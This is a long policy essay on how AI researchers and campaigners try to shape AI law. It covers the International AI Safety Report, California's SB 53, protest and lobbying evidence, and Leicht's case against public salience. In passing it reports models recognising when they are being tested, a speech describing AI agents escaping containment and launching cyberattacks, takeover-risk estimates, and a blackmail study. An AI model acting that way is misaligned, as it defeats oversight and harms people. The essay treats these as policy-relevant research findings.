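Secondments put a researcher in the office where people write the rules. Kiri Wagstaff worked on machine learning for space exploration at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for two decades before advising Congress on AI. She described the advisory job to a summer school in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025). An adviser like this can answer a question on the day a staff member is drafting a clause. Testimony is easier to arrange but usually depends on an invitation from the majority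 party.

Technical standards attract the least public notice. Committees of engineers and researchers write documents on how to test a system or manage its risks, and lawmakers then refer to these documents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish their approach to incorporating national and international standards. A researcher who gets a good test into a recognised standard can therefore influence what those companies have to explain. But companies can usually afford to send more people to the committees than universities can.

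### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments commissioned the main attempt at an expert consensus on AI. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who had signed the call for a pause, chairs the resulting series of reports. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, appeared in February 2026 and reviews research published before December 2025. A team of more than 30 people wrote it, with staff support from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. An advisory panel has one member from each of 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU.

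The writers send early drafts to specialists and a later draft to the panel, senior academics, companies and civil society groups. The senior academics include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers take up comments "where appropriate" and decide the final text without a vote. The consensus in the AI report is a text they could defend to reviewers who disagree with one another. The report carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, its contributors or the governments that supported it. In climate science, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. This is slow and gives each government a chance to weaken the wording, but it makes the result awkward for them to disown.

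Much of the latest edition covers harms that have already begun. Criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing severe risks, though most such measures were voluntary.

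On other questions, Bengio and colleagues were more reserved. They found no effect of AI on overall employment, only signs of falling demand for junior workers in some occupations, such as writing. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently. They described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act too late, but they made no policy recommendations. In Pielke's terms they were mostly science arbiters, who told governments what researchers knew and left the policy options to others.

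Parts of the report were soon out of date. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own. The team had published two interim updates between the first and second editions, but an official who relied on the February text in September would still have been out of date on the risk that worries many researchers most.

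The United Nations now has a similar body, which Bengio co-chairs. According to the UN, its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments and companies. The panel's preliminary report in July 2026 described the same dilemma over evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Mila says the next report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

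### From the report to a California law

No national law can be traced clearly to the International AI Safety Report, but parts of California's SB 53 can. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the state's governor, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on advanced AI. He objected to rules not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to *SB 53*, an early analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He then asked three leaders of research institutions to prepare a report.

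Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June and wrote that they built "directly upon" the first edition of the international report, which had appeared that January. They took their summary of AI's abilities and risks from it, along with the evidence dilemma. Unlike the international team, they also asked which rules would produce the missing evidence. They proposed making developers disclose more, protecting whistleblowers, supporting outside evaluation and setting up a system for reporting accidents.

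SB 53 contains versions of most of these ideas, and the group's influence on it is unusually well documented for an academic report. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislative staff wrote that the bill "seeks to implement" the group's recommendations, and they cited the international report directly for its categories of risk. Lawmakers declared in the bill itself (California Legislature, *SB 53*) that the group had "recommended sound principles". Newsom also pointed to the experts' work when he signed the law on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, 2025).

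The people overlapped as well. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers in California, also belong to the writing group of the 2026 international report, and Bengio reviewed the California draft. This resembles Haas's account, in which a network carries a diagnosis from one government to another. Bengio played a similar role in Europe, where he chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The influence there came through his own role, and it is hard to say how much the international report added.

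The experts did not control the final content of California's law. They had called third-party evaluation a key instrument, but lawmakers responded to objections by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and the fight over SB 1047 had already forced the governor to promise an alternative. California might well have passed an AI law without the experts, though it would probably have been a different law.

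Claims that the international report influenced policy elsewhere are weaker. Australia decided to set up an AI safety institute after years of advocacy by experts, industry bodies and some politicians, according to ACS's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, but there is no sign that the report was decisive.

### What gets a legislator's attention

The largest experiment on AI experts and lawmakers took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages contained expert information, a story (such as the arrest of Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly identified him), or, as a control, only the think tank's background. Each type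 came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on a link to further material, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, which the researchers treated as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had engaged with the control message, about 13% would have engaged with either of the others. The ethical messages did as well as the economic ones with both parties.

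This is moderately good news for researchers. A fact sheet from experts engaged more legislators than a plain introduction did, but it did no better than a good story, even on a technical subject where one might expect it to. Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in their account of the study, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, that legislatures with more staff engaged more, while those with the least access to information engaged less. Legislators in states without AI laws were also more responsive, so the effect may have shrunk as states have gained experience.

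However, an aide may have made the click, and nobody measured whether the legislator's views, bills or votes changed. Better evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told a random group of mayors about studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But a reminder letter is cheap, brings in money and has no organised opponents, none of which is true of a law that restricts some of the world's richest companies.

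### Telling people that experts agree

Experts can also publicize how much they agree. Most people underestimate the scientific consensus on climate change, and communication researchers have tested what happens when people learn the real figure, usually given as 97%. Bojana Večkalov and colleagues ran the broadest test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 people. The message greatly improved participants' estimates of the consensus, but it only slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it. It did not directly increase support for public action.

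Telling people that experts agree can sometimes change their behaviour. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues reported that about 90% of the Czech doctors they surveyed trusted the vaccines, while the public thought only half did. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by around four percentage points, and the effect lasted for months. But these people could act on the message simply by making an appointment, and a voter who learns that experts agree about AI has no such simple step to take.

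There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI, and a truthful consensus message would be harder to write. The 2023 statement on extinction shows how many researchers signed, but not what share of the field they make up. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* measured shares. It found researchers divided over whether progress should be faster or slower, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserves higher priority. Experts could truthfully publicise that agreement, but it concerns research funding more than binding law. A stronger claim could lead a well-known colleague to contradict it in public, and even modest dissent can reduce support for a policy.

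### Whether advocacy costs researchers trust

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether campaigning damages scientists' credibility. They showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. One version only reported a finding, while others described risks, weighed policies, urged action in general or backed a specific measure. The scientist was about as credible when he called for limits on carbon emissions from coal plants as when he only reported the finding. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations. So the policy he chose seems to have mattered more than whether he advocated one. But each respondent saw only one post, and no opponent attacked him for it.

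Endorsing a candidate does more damage to trust. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, and the following year Floyd Zhang told a randomly chosen part of a sample of more than 4,000 Americans about the endorsement. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) reports that the news sharply reduced trust in *Nature* among Trump supporters, who also asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines and trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

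For *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg asked Americans to rate invented academics whose social media posts ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Respondents trusted the academics less the more partisan their posts were, in either direction. But in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a survey of nearly 72,000 people, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found that 83% thought scientists should communicate with the public and 52% thought they should be more involved in policymaking.

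Together these studies suggest that researchers can ask for an AI law without losing much trust, as long as they don't ask people to vote for a party. A researcher who calls for compulsory safety tests is in a position more like Wilson's than *Nature*'s, at least while so many Americans agree with neither party on AI. Early American policymaking on AI looked bipartisan, but Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asks whether it will remain so. If one party became identified with the demand for regulation, even a technical recommendation could sound like an endorsement of that party.

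Bengio has more at stake here than most because he chairs the international report, which recommends no policies, and has also urged governments to act in a speech to the Security Council. An opponent could use the speech to portray the report as advocacy. None of the experiments tested someone who fills both roles.

Researchers have a good deal of trust to lose. In October 2026, when Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts outside government and the AI industry. A new federal agency came next with 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%. The word "independent" probably raised the experts' share, and voters may trust an academic with company funding less. The question was also about who should regulate AI, so it doesn't directly measure whether people would punish a politician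 for rejecting experts' advice.

### When officials ignore the advice

Officials can commission a report and then do nothing about it, and in most countries they lose no votes for this. The first edition of the international report came out days before a summit of governments in Paris in February 2025. The physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent campaigner for AI safety, complained that the summit should at least have addressed the concerns raised in the report, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The chair of a parliamentary committee pointed out that Britain, which hosted the report's secretariat, had still not produced its promised AI bill, according to the law firm Wiggin. The United States commented on drafts of the second edition but then declined to back it. Neither government appears to have suffered politically.

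Defenders of the expert route reply that a law can make advice harder to ignore. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions, and ministers must publish a response. If ministers set a different carbon budget from the one the committee recommends, they must explain why. They can still reject the advice, but they must do so publicly, and opponents and journalists can use their reasons against them. California's SB 53 has a weaker requirement. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers, but legislators don't have to respond.

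Expert advice can also be valuable long before anyone acts on it, because a government tends to use whatever proposal is ready when one of Kingdon's policy windows opens. California's experts took nine months after the veto to produce their report, and legislators passed a law based on it three months later. If the experts had started when the legislators did, the bill might have had much less research behind it.

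Both replies depend on someone in office already wanting to act. Newsom had vetoed one bill and needed another. British ministers accepted the duty to answer their climate advisers because Parliament had voted for it by a large majority, after a public campaign by environmental groups. Expert advice is much less useful when the government is unwilling to act.

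## The case for mobilising the public

A government that doesn't want to regulate AI can usually ignore experts without losing votes, so some campaigners want voters to punish inaction. They argue that researchers already know many ways to make AI safer, but these measures are expensive, companies won't adopt them unless their competitors do too, and governments won't impose them without pressure. On this view, the main obstacle is a lack of political will, meaning the willingness of people in power to make sacrifices for safety.

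### Why campaigners blame a lack of political will

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, makes this case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). The essay quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Shlegeris thinks companies could avoid much of the danger by taking about 40 known measures, "none of which seem that hard", but he has become far more pessimistic about how many they will take. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. Companies could improve a lot by copying one another, since one that combined every company's best practices would score 59%.

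Competition discourages AI companies from doing extra testing, because it can delay a product by months and a rival that skips the tests may win the customers. *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

Governments, however, hear mostly from the companies. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In the US Congress, 40 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, but the head of CeSIA counted only about three who would push for safety at some cost to themselves. These are partly the impressions of someone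 who acknowledges in the essay that their organisation does this kind of advocacy.

The essay describes two ways to create political will. Campaigners can convince the few hundred or few thousand people who shape policy, or they can make inaction politically damaging by drawing public attention to the issue. The author thinks both matter but writes mostly about the first, because few of the people who shape policy have ever had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. A reader can therefore accept that political will is the bottleneck and still doubt that rallies are the best way to increase it.

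### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, tries to estimate how much political will is worth. He describes four levels of effort. Under Plan D, which is roughly today's situation, the leading company doesn't take the danger very seriously, and perhaps ten of its employees try to put safety measures in place. Under Plan C, the company spends most of its lead over its rivals, a matter of months, on safety. Under Plan B, the American government helps its companies get further ahead, giving them one to three years for safety work. Under Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement that slows development for perhaps a decade.

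Greenblatt put the risk of a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. If a campaign made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, the overall risk would fall by 0.38 points by his estimates, a large reduction for a single campaign.

These figures are one person's judgement, based on the assumption that AI systems capable of taking over will arrive fairly soon. Someone who rejects that assumption has little reason to accept the rest. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start, as Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The figures also depend on researchers using the extra time well, and the 7% estimate depends on governments carrying out the agreement almost perfectly. By July 2026 Greenblatt had raised his estimate for Plan A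 to about 19%, which would reduce the benefit in the example to 0.26 points.

That month he and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, until 2040. Hamamoto reports that their estimates of the takeover risk range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo) under Plan D, and from 19% to 30% under Plan A. All of them therefore expect Plan A to reduce the risk substantially, though they wrote the plan together, so their judgements of it are not independent. They gave it a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

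The scenario also assumes the public attention that campaigners are trying to create. In it, AI is the main topic of the 2028 presidential election, as Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A president proposes a deal to China only after that. The CeSIA essay objects that this kind of planning treats political will as fixed, when campaigners could increase it.

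### How the campaigns differ

Campaigners who want politicians to act on AI risk disagree about whom to pressure and how openly to talk about extinction. PauseAI, an international movement founded in 2023, asks people to attend protests and demand a pause in the development of the most advanced systems. Its rally on 21 November 2026 drew around 1,000 people, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). On 5 December, hundreds more marched through central London with Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK. They wanted both AI regulation and a halt to data centre expansion, so their numbers are a poor measure of alarm about AI itself.

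A nationwide US protest in October called for a freeze on rapid AI development, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Other protests have been tiny. Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen people at one, in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. There is no sign that any of these protests has changed a government's policy.

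ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, starts with legislators. In Britain, its staff brief them privately and ask them to sign a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. It also gives citizens tools for writing to politicians and journalists. Between December 2024 and May 2026, about three full-time staff collected 125 signatures from members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. About half of the uncommitted politicians they met agreed to sign. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to an allied group and let ControlAI comment on their draft.

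The public played a small part in this. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. Letters seem to have achieved much more in Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and within 18 months the government had announced a climate bill. But that campaign had at least 120 staff and an alliance of more than 100 groups, and it dealt with a problem that most voters already recognised.

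ControlAI's supporters in Parliament have not yet secured a law. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers control most of what Parliament passes, and AI companies have far better access to them than ControlAI does. lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

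ControlAI has since used the same method in Canada and the United States. Canadian MPs and senators from several parties have signed a statement asking their country to negotiate a verifiable international ban, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. ControlAI also reports briefing more than 100 members of the US Congress and staff since mid-2025.

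The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, spent most of its history on technical research before it turned to public communication. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want readers to press politicians for an international halt. Nobody knows how many have done so, but MIRI's head, Malo Bourgon, has testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) attributes those hearings to ControlAI's lobbying.

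People who favour plain warnings think cautious campaigners leave officials unaware of the danger. The head of CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that about 34% contained the word "cyber" but only about 1% mentioned superintelligence. On a broader reading, about 7% raised some concern about loss of control. In another consultation, around ten organisations wrote a joint submission that named no specific risk, because they feared officials would otherwise stop reading.

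The Seismic Foundation takes nearly the opposite approach to MIRI's. Based on its own message test, it suggests reaching people through things they already worry about, such as jobs or mental health. In March 2026 it signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A teachers' union can reach many people who would not attend a PauseAI rally.

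A broad coalition may have to ask for less, though. *Say No To Reckless AI*, an online declaration that anyone can sign, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. But the short pledge beside the signature form leaves out the ban and asks governments and companies to protect "human dignity, creativity, work and relationships" and to hold powerful AI companies accountable, which almost any politician could claim to be doing.

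Election campaigns ask for donations and votes. Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, competes with the industry-backed Leading the Future, and the 2026 midterms were the first general election for both. An advertisement could tell a voter about her congressman's record on AI. The head of CeSIA welcomes campaign spending but thinks it rarely reaches the advisers and officials who draft and enforce the rules.

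### Evidence that mobilisation works

It is hard to tell whether protests change policy, because a big rally may only show that local people already agreed with its cause. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott used rainfall to address this problem. They studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept some people at home, and where it fell that day was largely a matter of luck. They compared places that got rain with places that stayed dry but had been about equally likely to get it.

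Places where it stayed dry on the day of the rallies had larger rallies and cast more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. Each extra protester added roughly seven to fourteen Republican votes. Members of Congress whose districts had larger protests also voted more conservatively, so the rallies seem to have influenced politicians already in office.

This study is good evidence that a protest can create political pressure, although rain falls over whole regions at once, so it has fewer independent comparisons than its number of counties suggests. AI campaigners can't assume their protests would have the same effect. Hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies, and the movement stayed stronger afterwards in places where the weather had been good. Its supporters could also express their anger by voting for one party, while about half of Americans agree with neither party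 on AI.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow found that peaceful Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 drew news coverage of civil rights and moved public opinion in the protesters' favour, especially when police or white mobs attacked them. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in nearby counties. When protesters themselves used violence, news coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and disorder. Wasow used differences in rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. He concluded that this shift probably won Richard Nixon that year's presidential election.

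Wasow's finding about peaceful protest is less secure than his finding about violence, because the locations of the peaceful protests weren't random. AI marchers are also unlikely to face the brutality that put civil rights protesters on front pages. The warning about violence may apply more directly to AI protests. Wired reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. An actual attack could easily shift the debate from AI to extremists.

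In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole tested messages from constituents more directly by randomly choosing which Michigan legislators would receive calls about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. However, no rich industry was fighting that bill, and such calls may achieve less in Britain, where party leaders usually tell MPs how to vote.

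Persuading voters is harder than mobilising those who already agree. The CeSIA essay cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. Since most Americans already want more regulation of AI, campaigners can probably gain more by getting some of them to call a legislator than by convincing the rest.

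### Videos without a political demand

Online videos can reach far more people than a rally, but some people inside the movement complain that the videos waste their audience. AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by 80,000 Hours, gets millions of views, yet critics say it mainly tries to turn viewers into newsletter subscribers. Celia Ford reported for the news site Transformer on Plz Don't Kill Us, a training programme for influencers. Its organisers judged success by views per dollar and let participants choose not to post about AI. Many still repeated the message that AI will kill everyone. A video like that could frighten viewers without telling them which bill to raise with their member of Congress.

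Newsletter subscribers can still become useful later. ControlAI's mailing list, for example, has more than 200,000 subscribers, and the emails to British politicians came from people on it, though ControlAI had to ask them to write. In *On Pessimization*, the researcher Richard Ngo argues that alarm without concrete proposals can make things worse, for instance by inspiring people to found new AI companies. The head of CeSIA partly agrees but replies that campaigners now have plenty to ask for, such as enforcement of the EU's code of practice.

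### Whether campaigning takes effort away from research

Some people object that campaigning takes talent and money away from research. The CeSIA essay estimates that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and that about 500 people work in non-technical AI safety organisations worldwide. If the American ratio held among those 500, there would be about 390 researchers and 110 advocates, and about 140 researchers would have to switch to even the numbers. That would remove more than a third of governance researchers without taking anyone away from technical work. Most people who attend rallies wouldn't otherwise do AI research.

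Campaigning for a slowdown and technical safety research also help each other. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that working for a slowdown doesn't conflict with trying to make superintelligence safe in case the race continues. A slowdown would give technical researchers more time, and campaigners need the researchers' findings. The head of CeSIA, for example, uses the blackmail study *Agentic Misalignment* in every presentation to policymakers.

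The case for mobilising the public doesn't require every researcher to become a campaigner. Someone close to a reliable test for deception in AI systems would probably do more good by finishing it than by phoning politicians. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and more political will would not solve that problem by itself, but the CeSIA essay argues that it would give researchers time to solve it. The essay also predicts that AI will take over much of the research before it can help people reach agreement, which would make the shortage of campaigners more serious.

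## The case for keeping technical AI policy out of the spotlight

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects public attention to lead to worse AI laws, while campaigners who mobilise voters expect it to lead to better ones. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), he argues that politicians who take up a salient AI issue will follow wider grievances about the economy or big companies and give little weight to the merits of a particular rule. He advises advocates to settle technical questions while few people are watching, and to prepare proposals for the issues that will become salient anyway.

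### Why salience might make AI policy worse

AI's effects are hard to see, and Leicht thinks people will misjudge both the good and the bad ones. A drug that AI helped to discover reaches patients years later, and few of them will credit AI. A company that lays off 500 people and blames AI makes the news the same day, even if it would have laid them off anyway. Some of the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, may show no clear signs before a disaster. Voters will therefore know that AI matters long before they can tell which effects it has caused.

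Politicians tend to fit a new issue into what they already campaign on. Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong critic of corporate power, wants to halt data centre construction, while Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, has begun to attack AI developers. Whether their proposals succeed then depends mainly on how voters feel about prices and jobs and on what else is in the news, neither of which AI specialists control. Leicht therefore regards seeking public attention as a gamble that makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and he accepts that someone who thinks disaster is almost certain may want to take it. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 fit his account, since more voters worried about electricity bills than about harms from AI.

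Public attention does the most harm to rules that have to be precise. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht gave the example of restricting the release of powerful models to the public. A law like that sounds strict, and a politician could easily campaign on it. But a company could respond by keeping its best model for internal use, where someone could still steal it or the company could lose control of it.

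Leicht argued in an earlier essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, that popular movements also find it hard to change their demands. If campaigners had united around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, their demand would be unworkable today. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could count the deaths. AI campaigners have no similar way to show how many catastrophes a law has prevented, so their supporters may see a change of demand as a betrayal.

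### Policies that need salience and policies it harms

Some policies have no chance without public pressure. Leicht's main example is large-scale redistribution to people who lose work to AI. Job losses will probably become a public issue whatever advocates do, so he suggests working out now which useful policies an angry politician could propose. Some candidates have called for a token tax, which charges companies for the amount of AI processing they use. This tax would charge two firms the same if each spent $1 million on AI, even if one kept all its staff and the other dismissed half. Leicht prefers a higher corporate income tax, which would raise money from whichever companies profit and would, he thinks, work just as well in a speech.

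*Press Play To Continue* (2026) argues that public attention harms safety rules for the most advanced models and international treaties on AI, because a crude version of either can be worse than nothing. It proposes starting with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection. Independent assessors would then check whether companies keep their promises, and lawmakers would write narrow rules for any problems that emerged. To allow time for this, groups that fund election campaigns could encourage politicians to talk about other topics.

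Whether a crude safety law is worse than none depends on the rule. California's legislators weakened SB 53, but it still makes companies disclose more than before. A ban on building data centres in one country is much more likely to go wrong if lawmakers leave out half of the plan.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced such a ban on 25 March 2026. Their bill would stop the construction of AI data centres across the United States until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, workers shared in the gains, and data centres did not raise electricity prices or damage the environment, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez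 Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reported that the House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June.

Leicht believes the left of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because the issue fits its wider case against large corporations. Safety advocates got its politicians interested sooner and supplied some of their language about catastrophe. But the bill's fate now depends more on what Americans think of democratic socialism than on AI safety. He gives it almost no chance of passing and notes that moderate Democrats attacked it within hours.

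Leicht would oppose the bill even if it could pass. If companies couldn't build data centres in America, investment, chips and researchers would gradually move elsewhere, perhaps to less democratic countries. Preventing this would require an international treaty, which could take years to negotiate. He expects politicians facing an election to pass the domestic ban, claim a victory and leave the treaty for later.

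A supporter of a pause replied in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* that this argument assumes safety advocates have just enough power to popularise a pause but too little to influence its terms. The supporter argued that a pause could pass only if politicians widely understood the danger, and that they would then see why it had to be international. Leicht answered that a small group can damage its own cause without being able to steer a larger movement. He seems to be right about the bargaining. Groups worried about jobs or electricity prices are larger than groups worried about extinction, and could give up the export ban without losing much that they want.

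### Low-profile laws in Congress

Leicht's approach requires Congress to pass laws that few voters are asking for. In 2021, *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*, published in the newsletter Slow Boring, listed substantial laws that both parties had passed with little publicity, despite Congress's reputation for deadlock. In 2015 Congress rewrote federal school policy. In 2020 it approved $35 billion for clean energy research and ordered cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The energy law probably passed more easily because nobody called it a climate bill. The article argues that a well-known success helps the president, so the opposing party has a reason to block any bill that gets wide attention. When a bill gets little attention, the party's members can vote for it if they like it without appearing to help the president.

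Two political scientists interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking* give this case some support. John Lovett found that coverage encourages ordinary members to push their own versions of a bill, which makes it harder for leaders to hold a majority together. Mary Layton Atkinson gave people descriptions of the same education bill, but told only some of them that it had caused a partisan fight. Reading about the fight turned many people against the bill even when they liked its contents. She also found that important laws that passed narrowly got five times as much coverage as those with broad support, but this may only mean that conflict attracts reporters.

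Congress can also compromise when the public is paying attention, though attention may make it harder. Curry and Lee (2026) report in *Congress as Problem Solver* that the average law of the past 50 years passed the House with 78% support and the Senate with 77 votes. Between 1985 and 2024, majority parties announced 312 priorities and turned 152 of them into law, but they passed only 14% of those laws without significant support from the minority party. The $2.2 trillion pandemic relief act of March 2020 was front-page news, and it passed because each party accepted the other's main demands. Many bills that get little attention probably pass because nobody powerful objects to them, but AI companies object to many proposals to regulate AI.

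A law that passes with little public attention can also be undone with little public attention. At the end of 2020, Congress voted to make shell companies tell the Treasury who owns them, as part of an anti-money-laundering law on Slow Boring's list. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted American companies, with little public protest. Highly publicized partisan laws are also vulnerable. In 2025, Republicans set out to remove many of the green energy tax credits that Democrats had passed without Republican votes three years earlier.

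### How Europe turned against genetically modified crops

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato paste made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes, meaning that scientists had directly altered the tomatoes' DNA. The paste carried a clear GM label and sold well. The European Union had regulated GM crops since 1990 under a directive that few voters had heard of, and officials considered each crop separately with the help of scientific advisers.

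A month later the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it destroyed much of the public's trust in officials who vouched for food safety. That autumn, American shipments of soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could no longer tell whether their food contained GM soya. In January 1997 the European Commission approved a GM maize that almost no member government had supported. Environmental groups campaigned against the crops, British newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food", and by 1999 supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

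In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. Since April 2004 food companies have had to label any product in which GM material makes up more than 0.9% of an ingredient. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. Since 2015 governments have been able to ban GM crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show that the crops do harm. Of the then 28 member states, 17 promptly did so across their whole territory. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it is in Spain.

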